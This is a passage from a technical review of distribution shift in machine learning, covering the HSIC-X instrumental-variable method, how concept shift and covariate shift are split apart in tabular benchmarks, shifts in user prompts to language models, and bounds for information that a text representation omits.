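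Their method, HSIC-X, is for cases in which an unobserved variable affects both the input and the label. Ability, for example, may increase both a person's education and their wages. Even a model that captured the true effect of education on wages would have residuals that include the effect of ability, and so depend on education. Training the model to make its residuals independent of education would therefore give the wrong answer. HSIC-X instead uses an instrument $Z$, a variable that affects the input but is related to the label only through it. Growing up near a college may be an instrument if it makes people more likely to study but has no other connection with their wages. The residuals of the true function are independent of $Z$.

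The usual method, two-stage least squares, requires only that the residuals be uncorrelated with the instrument. Independence is a stronger condition and can identify the effect in more cases. Suppose that $X = ZU + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + U + \varepsilon_Y$, where $Z$, the hidden variable $U$ and the two noise terms are independent and standard normal. The instrument changes the spread of $X$ but not its mean, so the residuals $Y - \theta X$ are uncorrelated with $Z$ for every slope $\theta$. Their variance at a given value of $Z$, however, is

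$$\big(1 + (1-\theta)Z\big)^2 + (1-\theta)^2 + 1,$$

which is constant only for the true slope, $\theta = 1$.

HSIC-X starts from the least-squares solution and minimises the HSIC between the residuals and the instrument. If a test then rejects independence, the method restarts from random parameters. In simulations with 1,000 observations, it estimated the true function more accurately than two-stage least squares in almost every setting. It did about as well as a version that started from the true parameters, so local minima were seldom a problem. With neural networks, it also did better than two methods that rely only on the residuals being uncorrelated with the instrument.

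The method gives a guarantee against shifts as well. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if the residuals are independent of the instrument, the risk stays the same under any change in the instrument's distribution that produces no new values. The argument behind the kernel bound extends this to residuals that are only nearly independent. If $w(Z)$ is the density ratio of the instrument, and $w$ and the loss are in the two RKHSs,

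$$R_Q(h) - R_P(h) = \operatorname{Cov}_P\big(w(Z),\, \ell(Y - h(X))\big) \le \|w\|\,\|\ell\|\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,\, Y - h(X))}.$$

This covers some shifts that the covariate shift assumption excludes, because a change in the instrument $Z$ can change $P(Y \mid X)$ when $X$ and $Y$ have a hidden common cause. It instead requires $P(X, Y \mid Z)$ to stay the same.

Many predictors may have residuals that are independent of the instrument, and a second version, HSIC-X-pen, is designed to find the one with the lowest risk. It adds an ordinary loss to the HSIC term and gives that loss as much weight as possible while the residuals still pass the independence test. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the lowest-risk predictor with independent residuals also has the lowest possible worst-case risk over a set of shifts if at least one of those shifts is strong enough to remove the hidden link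 between the label and the inputs that the instrument affects.

In simulated data where one input depends on the instrument and another doesn't, HSIC-X-pen was much more stable than least squares as the shift grew, and in most cases it had a lower error than anchor regression. The true causal function was the most stable, but it did worse under small shifts because it doesn't use the information that the input unaffected by the instrument gives about a hidden cause of the label.

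Unlike the HSIC-loss, HSIC-X has been a benchmark in other researchers' work, including *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025). The main application of HSIC-X to real data estimates the effect of a year of education on the logarithm of wages for 3,010 young American men, using whether they grew up near a four-year college as the instrument.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
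| Least squares | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
| HSIC-X | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

The HSIC-X estimate corresponds to about 17% higher wages for each year of education. Its interval is half as wide as that of two-stage least squares and excludes the least-squares estimate. But nobody knows the true effect, and the narrower interval depends on the stronger assumption that the errors are independent of the instrument. That assumption fails if wages vary more among men who grew up near a college, for reasons other than education. The residuals of the true function then depend on the instrument, and HSIC-X may reject that function.

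## How well does covariate shift describe real changes in data?

Most of the bounds above assume that $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same at source and target. Researchers who have checked this on tabular data have usually found that it differs, and that this change often reduces accuracy more than the change in the inputs does. There is less evidence on language models, and it is harder to interpret.

### Why testing the assumption takes target labels

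An analyst at the second hospital may know that half of its patients are 80 or over, but not who will have a stroke. If the stroke probabilities are the same as at the first hospital (0.05 for younger patients and 0.40 for older ones), a model that always predicts "no stroke" has a risk of 0.225. If the second hospital's patients are frailer and the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.50, the risk is 0.30. No test based on the unlabelled data can distinguish these cases, however many patients the analyst has, because those data look the same in both. A test can detect the change in the age mix, but that change is no evidence about the stroke probabilities.

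With labels for some target patients, the analyst can split the change in risk into a part due to $P(X)$ and a part due to $P(Y \mid X)$. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this with a shared distribution $S$, which favours inputs that are common at both hospitals. Its density is proportional to $p(x)\,q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. With $m_P$ and $m_Q$ as the conditional risks at source and target,

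$$\begin{aligned} R_Q(h) - R_P(h) = {} & \big(\mathbb{E}_S[m_P(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[m_P(X)]\big) \\ & + \mathbb{E}_S\big[m_Q(X) - m_P(X)\big] \\ & + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[m_Q(X)] - \mathbb{E}_S[m_Q(X)]\big). \end{aligned}$$

The middle line is the part due to the change in $P(Y \mid X)$, because it compares the two conditional risks on the same inputs. In the other two lines, only the distribution of the inputs changes.

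| Age | Source share | Target share | Share under $S$ | $m_P$ | $m_Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.794 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 80 and over | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.206 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

For the hospital with frailer patients, the four averages are 0.085, 0.122, 0.182 and 0.300. The three parts are therefore 0.037, 0.060 and 0.118, which add up to the total increase of 0.215. Concept shift is the second part and accounts for 28% of the increase.

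That percentage depends on the choice of $S$. The simpler two-part formula given earlier compares the conditional risks on the target's own inputs, where older patients are more common, and attributes 0.075, or 35%, to concept shift. But it requires $m_P$ at every target input, and under support mismatch $m_P$ is undefined at some of them. Cai and colleagues avoid this by comparing only inputs that both hospitals have, and they report that other reasonable choices of $S$ led to similar conclusions in practice. The last part of their decomposition includes the loss on inputs that the source never produces, whatever their labels, so a large last part is not evidence that covariate shift holds for those inputs.

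To estimate the split, the analyst trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, its predicted probability that $x$ comes from the target is $q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. Up to a constant, this probability is the weight that turns the source into $S$, and one minus it is the weight that turns the target into $S$. These weights never exceed 1 before rescaling, so they are much more stable than density ratios.

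Cai and colleagues tried the method on models that use census data to predict whether someone has a job. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Source and target | $P(X)$, from source to $S$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$, from $S$ to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education omitted | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
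| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The standard errors are about one percentage point or less. In the first row, people in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so omitting education produces concept shift. Adding it to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. In the second row, the source contains nobody over 25, so reweighting can't help, but new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the third row, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers built these shifts themselves, so the examples show that the method finds a known cause but don't show how common each cause is.

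### Evidence from tabular data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this split to five datasets from the US census and traffic records. Its benchmark, WhyShift, includes 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs according to the results section, but 80% according to the introduction. The table shows the seven settings the paper examines most closely. The last column gives the $R^2$ of a straight line that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy, across 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each.

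| Setting | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to $P(Y \mid X)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxis, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
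| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last setting artificially, by sampling people by age, because the natural shifts offered few examples of covariate shift. In the two settings where the change in inputs caused most of the drop, the most accurate models on the source also tended to be the most accurate on the target, but source accuracy predicted target accuracy poorly in the other five.

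The 87% figure leaves out pairs with small drops in accuracy, and in many of those only the inputs may have changed, in a harmless way. It therefore doesn't measure how often $P(Y \mid X)$ changes in real applications. On several popular benchmarks that compare demographic groups, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest group as the best model trained on that smallest group. They take this as a sign that $P(Y \mid X)$ is largely the same across those groups. But concept shift was clearly the usual cause of the large accuracy losses they studied, and they suspect that it comes from missing inputs, such as local economic conditions that affect income.

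The same four researchers have since enlarged the study. The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and concept shift is still the most common kind. Distributionally robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and the tuning of its settings mattered more than the set of target distributions over which a method optimized for the worst case.

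Reddy and colleagues attribute concept shift to shifts in hidden confounders, the unobserved variables that affect both the inputs and the label. They studied eight datasets from the collection of yes-or-no prediction tasks introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They measured concept shift by $I(Y; E \mid X)$, the information that the environment $E$ (for example, the state someone lives in) provides about the label $Y$ once the inputs $X$ are known. This quantity is zero exactly when $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in every environment.

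Their estimates of it can't be right. Seven of the eight lie between 1.88 and 2.13, but a yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit of information, or 0.69 in natural units. The estimates also break the chain rule for mutual information,

$$I(X;E) + I(Y;E \mid X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E \mid Y),$$

in which both sides equal the total information that the environment provides about inputs and label together. For hospital readmission, the left side adds up to 2.13 and the right side to 0.175. Solving the equation for concept shift, using their other three estimates, gives much lower values.

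| Dataset | Covariate shift, $I(X;E)$ | Concept shift, as reported | Concept shift, from the chain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.097 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 0.108 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.147 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public coverage | 0.222 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 0.114 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Diabetes | 0.022 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.037 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
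| ASSISTments (education) | 0.306 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

If the other three estimates are accurate, all eight datasets have some concept shift, but it exceeds covariate shift in only three. The comparison with WhyShift is also inexact, because mutual information measures how much a distribution changes, not how much the change reduces accuracy.

Concept shift alone doesn't prove hidden confounding either. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders, and its suggestions included state economic policies that affect both household income and the use of food stamps. But they also note that states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. These rules change $P(Y \mid X)$ directly.

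Their results on the choice of inputs are more useful. A standard tree-based method averaged 69.9% accuracy in new environments when it used only the inputs that are clearly causes of the label, and 77.0% when it used all available inputs. Accuracy in familiar environments rose less, from 81.2% to 85.2%, so the gap between the two shrank from 11.3 to 8.2 points. One would expect this if the additional inputs partly stand in for something unobserved.

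### Changes in what users ask language models

Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be weaker in vision and language, because an image or text usually contains most of what someone needs to label it. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies how shifts in prompts affect language models. Its framework, LENS, uses 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024.

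They divided the prompts by time, by type of user (how early someone joined and how many prompts they sent) and by region, which gave 192 source-target pairs. They fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 27 source datasets, producing 81 models. For each pair, they also fine-tuned a comparison model on data that included the target's prompts. Both models answered 100 new target prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. MAUVE, the similarity score in the table, is close to 1 when two sets of prompts are similar, and random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

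| Kind of shift | Pairs | Similarity of prompts | Source model lost | Source model won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The source models lost 73% of comparisons on average. This loss rate is closer to regret than to performance change, because it compares two models on the same target prompts. It measures how often the other model's answer was better, not by how much, and it doesn't show whether the source model did worse on the target prompts than on the source prompts.

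The loss rates don't follow the measured shift in prompts. Prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between time periods, but the loss rate was twice as high for user groups. One likely reason is that the rival in the time comparisons trained on all months up to and including the target month. When the target was the sixth month, only about a sixth of the rival's training data came from that month. The rivals in the other comparisons may also have trained on near-copies of the test prompts, because heavy users often sent variations of one template, although no identical prompt appeared in both the training and test sets.

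Seegmiller and Preum call the change in prompts a covariate shift, but it isn't clear that $P(Y \mid X)$ stayed the same. The labels are the responses that the models learned to imitate, which came from several OpenAI models. The study has no breakdown by OpenAI model and doesn't control for it. If later users more often talked to a newer model, the same prompt would have received a different response later. The rival would then have learned from better responses, which could account for the small gap in the time comparisons.

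Better training responses in one group can't explain the results for user groups and regions, because each pair of groups is tested in both directions. A model that had learned from better responses would beat the other on both groups' prompts, so the average loss rate could be at most 50%. For the responses to produce a rate of 88%, those in each group would have to suit that group's prompts in particular. Regenerating all the responses with a single model would show how much of the effect comes from the prompts alone.

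The results apply to small models fine-tuned on 5,000 or 10,000 prompts from one population. A model that had trained on prompts from every region would probably gain much less from retraining on prompts from just one.

### What a representation of text leaves out

The covariate shift assumption can fail when a model compresses its inputs. Cai and colleagues show this with satellite images, using those from before 2013 as the source and those from 2016 onwards as the target. They attributed the loss of accuracy to changes in the inputs and to concept shift, treating each network's internal features as the inputs instead of the images. With ordinary training, changes in the features accounted for 7.4 points of the loss and concept shift for none. Using the same images, they then tried DANN, a method that trains the network to make source and target features hard to tell apart. Changes in the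 features now accounted for only 1.7 points, but concept shift accounted for 5.3, and accuracy on the target was no better.

In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) make a similar argument about text. Even if covariate shift holds given the full text $X$ and all relevant facts outside it, $Z$, it can fail given the numerical representation $\phi(X)$ that a model uses. $Z$ might include who wrote or labelled the text. The representation will probably also lose information that a human reader would notice, though it need not, since a numerical code can preserve a text exactly.

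The covariance formula for the performance change shows what goes missing. Let $w$ and $m$ be the density ratio and the conditional risk given everything, and let $w_\phi$ and $m_\phi$ be their source averages given only the representation. By the law of total covariance,

$$R_Q(h) - R_P(h) = \operatorname{Cov}_P(w_\phi,\, m_\phi) + \operatorname{Cov}_P(w - w_\phi,\; m - m_\phi).$$

Weighting and doubly robust correction based on the representation estimate only the first covariance. Lin and colleagues adapt a result from causal inference to bound the second:

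$$\big|\operatorname{Cov}_P(w - w_\phi,\; m - m_\phi)\big| \le \rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

Source labels and unlabelled target texts are enough to estimate $\sigma$ and $\nu$. Here $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square error when $m_\phi$ predicts individual losses, and $\nu^2$ is $\mathbb{E}_P[w_\phi^2]$. The other three quantities describe the omitted information. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the mean squared error $\sigma^2$ that including this information would remove, $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which including it would increase the second moment of the density ratio, and $\rho$ is the size of the correlation between $w - w_\phi$ and $m - m_\phi$. The two sides are equal when all five quantities take their true values. In practice, the user has to supply upper limits for $\rho$, $C_Y$ and $C_D$.

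In the earlier example where the data omit age, $\rho$ is 0.87, $C_Y$ is 0.17, $C_D$ and $\nu$ are 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.16, which gives the missing 2.4 percentage points. Including age would reduce the error in predicting individual losses by only 3%, yet without it the estimate misses the entire increase in risk. The paper mistakenly defines $\rho$ as the squared correlation, which would give a bound of 2.1 points in this example, less than the actual change. Its worst-case formula also mistakenly adds the allowance to the true target risk instead of to the estimate based on the representation.

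Lin and colleagues first applied the bound to GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems. The source was MATH, a set of competition problems that the model had probably seen in training. The targets were two altered versions, one with mostly superficial changes and a harder one that required different reasoning. Doubly robust estimates overstated performance on both targets, especially the harder one. The researchers then raised the product $\rho\,C_Y\,C_D$ until the bound matched the known target performance. The product was much larger for the harder version, and smallest when the representation came from GPT-4.1 itself.

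This experiment fitted the product to the known result, so it measures the gap but doesn't test the bound. The theory also requires that every target text could occur in the source, which is doubtful for newly altered problems. One of the simpler representations gave a negative estimate of $\nu^2$, which can't be negative because it is an average of squares.

In their other experiments, the researchers trained models to minimise the worst case under the bound. On Amazon reviews with artificial labels, where they knew what they had omitted, the advantage over doubly robust training grew with the strength of the omitted variables. On two datasets with real labels, a moderate allowance for omitted variables improved target performance, but a larger one made it worse. Performance was best with a product of about 0.8 for sentences rated by how positive they sound, and about 0.06 for hate speech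 on two social media sites. The researchers needed target labels to find those values, but they also show how to estimate the value roughly by comparing a simple representation with a richer one.

### Is the assumption still useful?

The WhyShift results support the view that the covariate shift assumption holds too rarely to guide practice. Wang and colleagues note that concept shift is common in their data, whereas machine learning research focuses heavily on covariate shift. They recommend finding out what has changed before choosing a method. Reddy and colleagues argue that methods that address only one kind of shift are ineffective, because hidden confounding produces several kinds at once.

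Others use covariate shift as a baseline, often because they have no target labels and need some assumption. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, estimate how well a model trained on cheap, imperfect labels would predict the true outcome in a new population. They assume the average outcome given the inputs stays the same there. They test their estimates on later data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and on census data on income, in both cases withholding the target outcomes until the estimates were made. Lin and colleagues also start from covariate shift and measure how far the data depart from it, since a product of zero in their bound means the representation omits nothing that matters.

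The two positions are closer than they look. The WhyShift paper relies on the same baseline to work out how much of each drop in performance was due to concept shift, and it reports that even a small labelled sample from the target was very helpful.

A hospital could use the assumption in the same way. In the opening example, the predicted risk at the second hospital under covariate shift is 0.225, but the actual risk is 0.30. If the prediction is exact, following about 260 randomly chosen patients gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A match between predicted and actual risk would be weaker evidence for the assumption than a mismatch would be against it, because a higher stroke probability at one age can offset a lower one at another. Comparing the two hospitals within each age group would reveal such changes, but it takes more patients.
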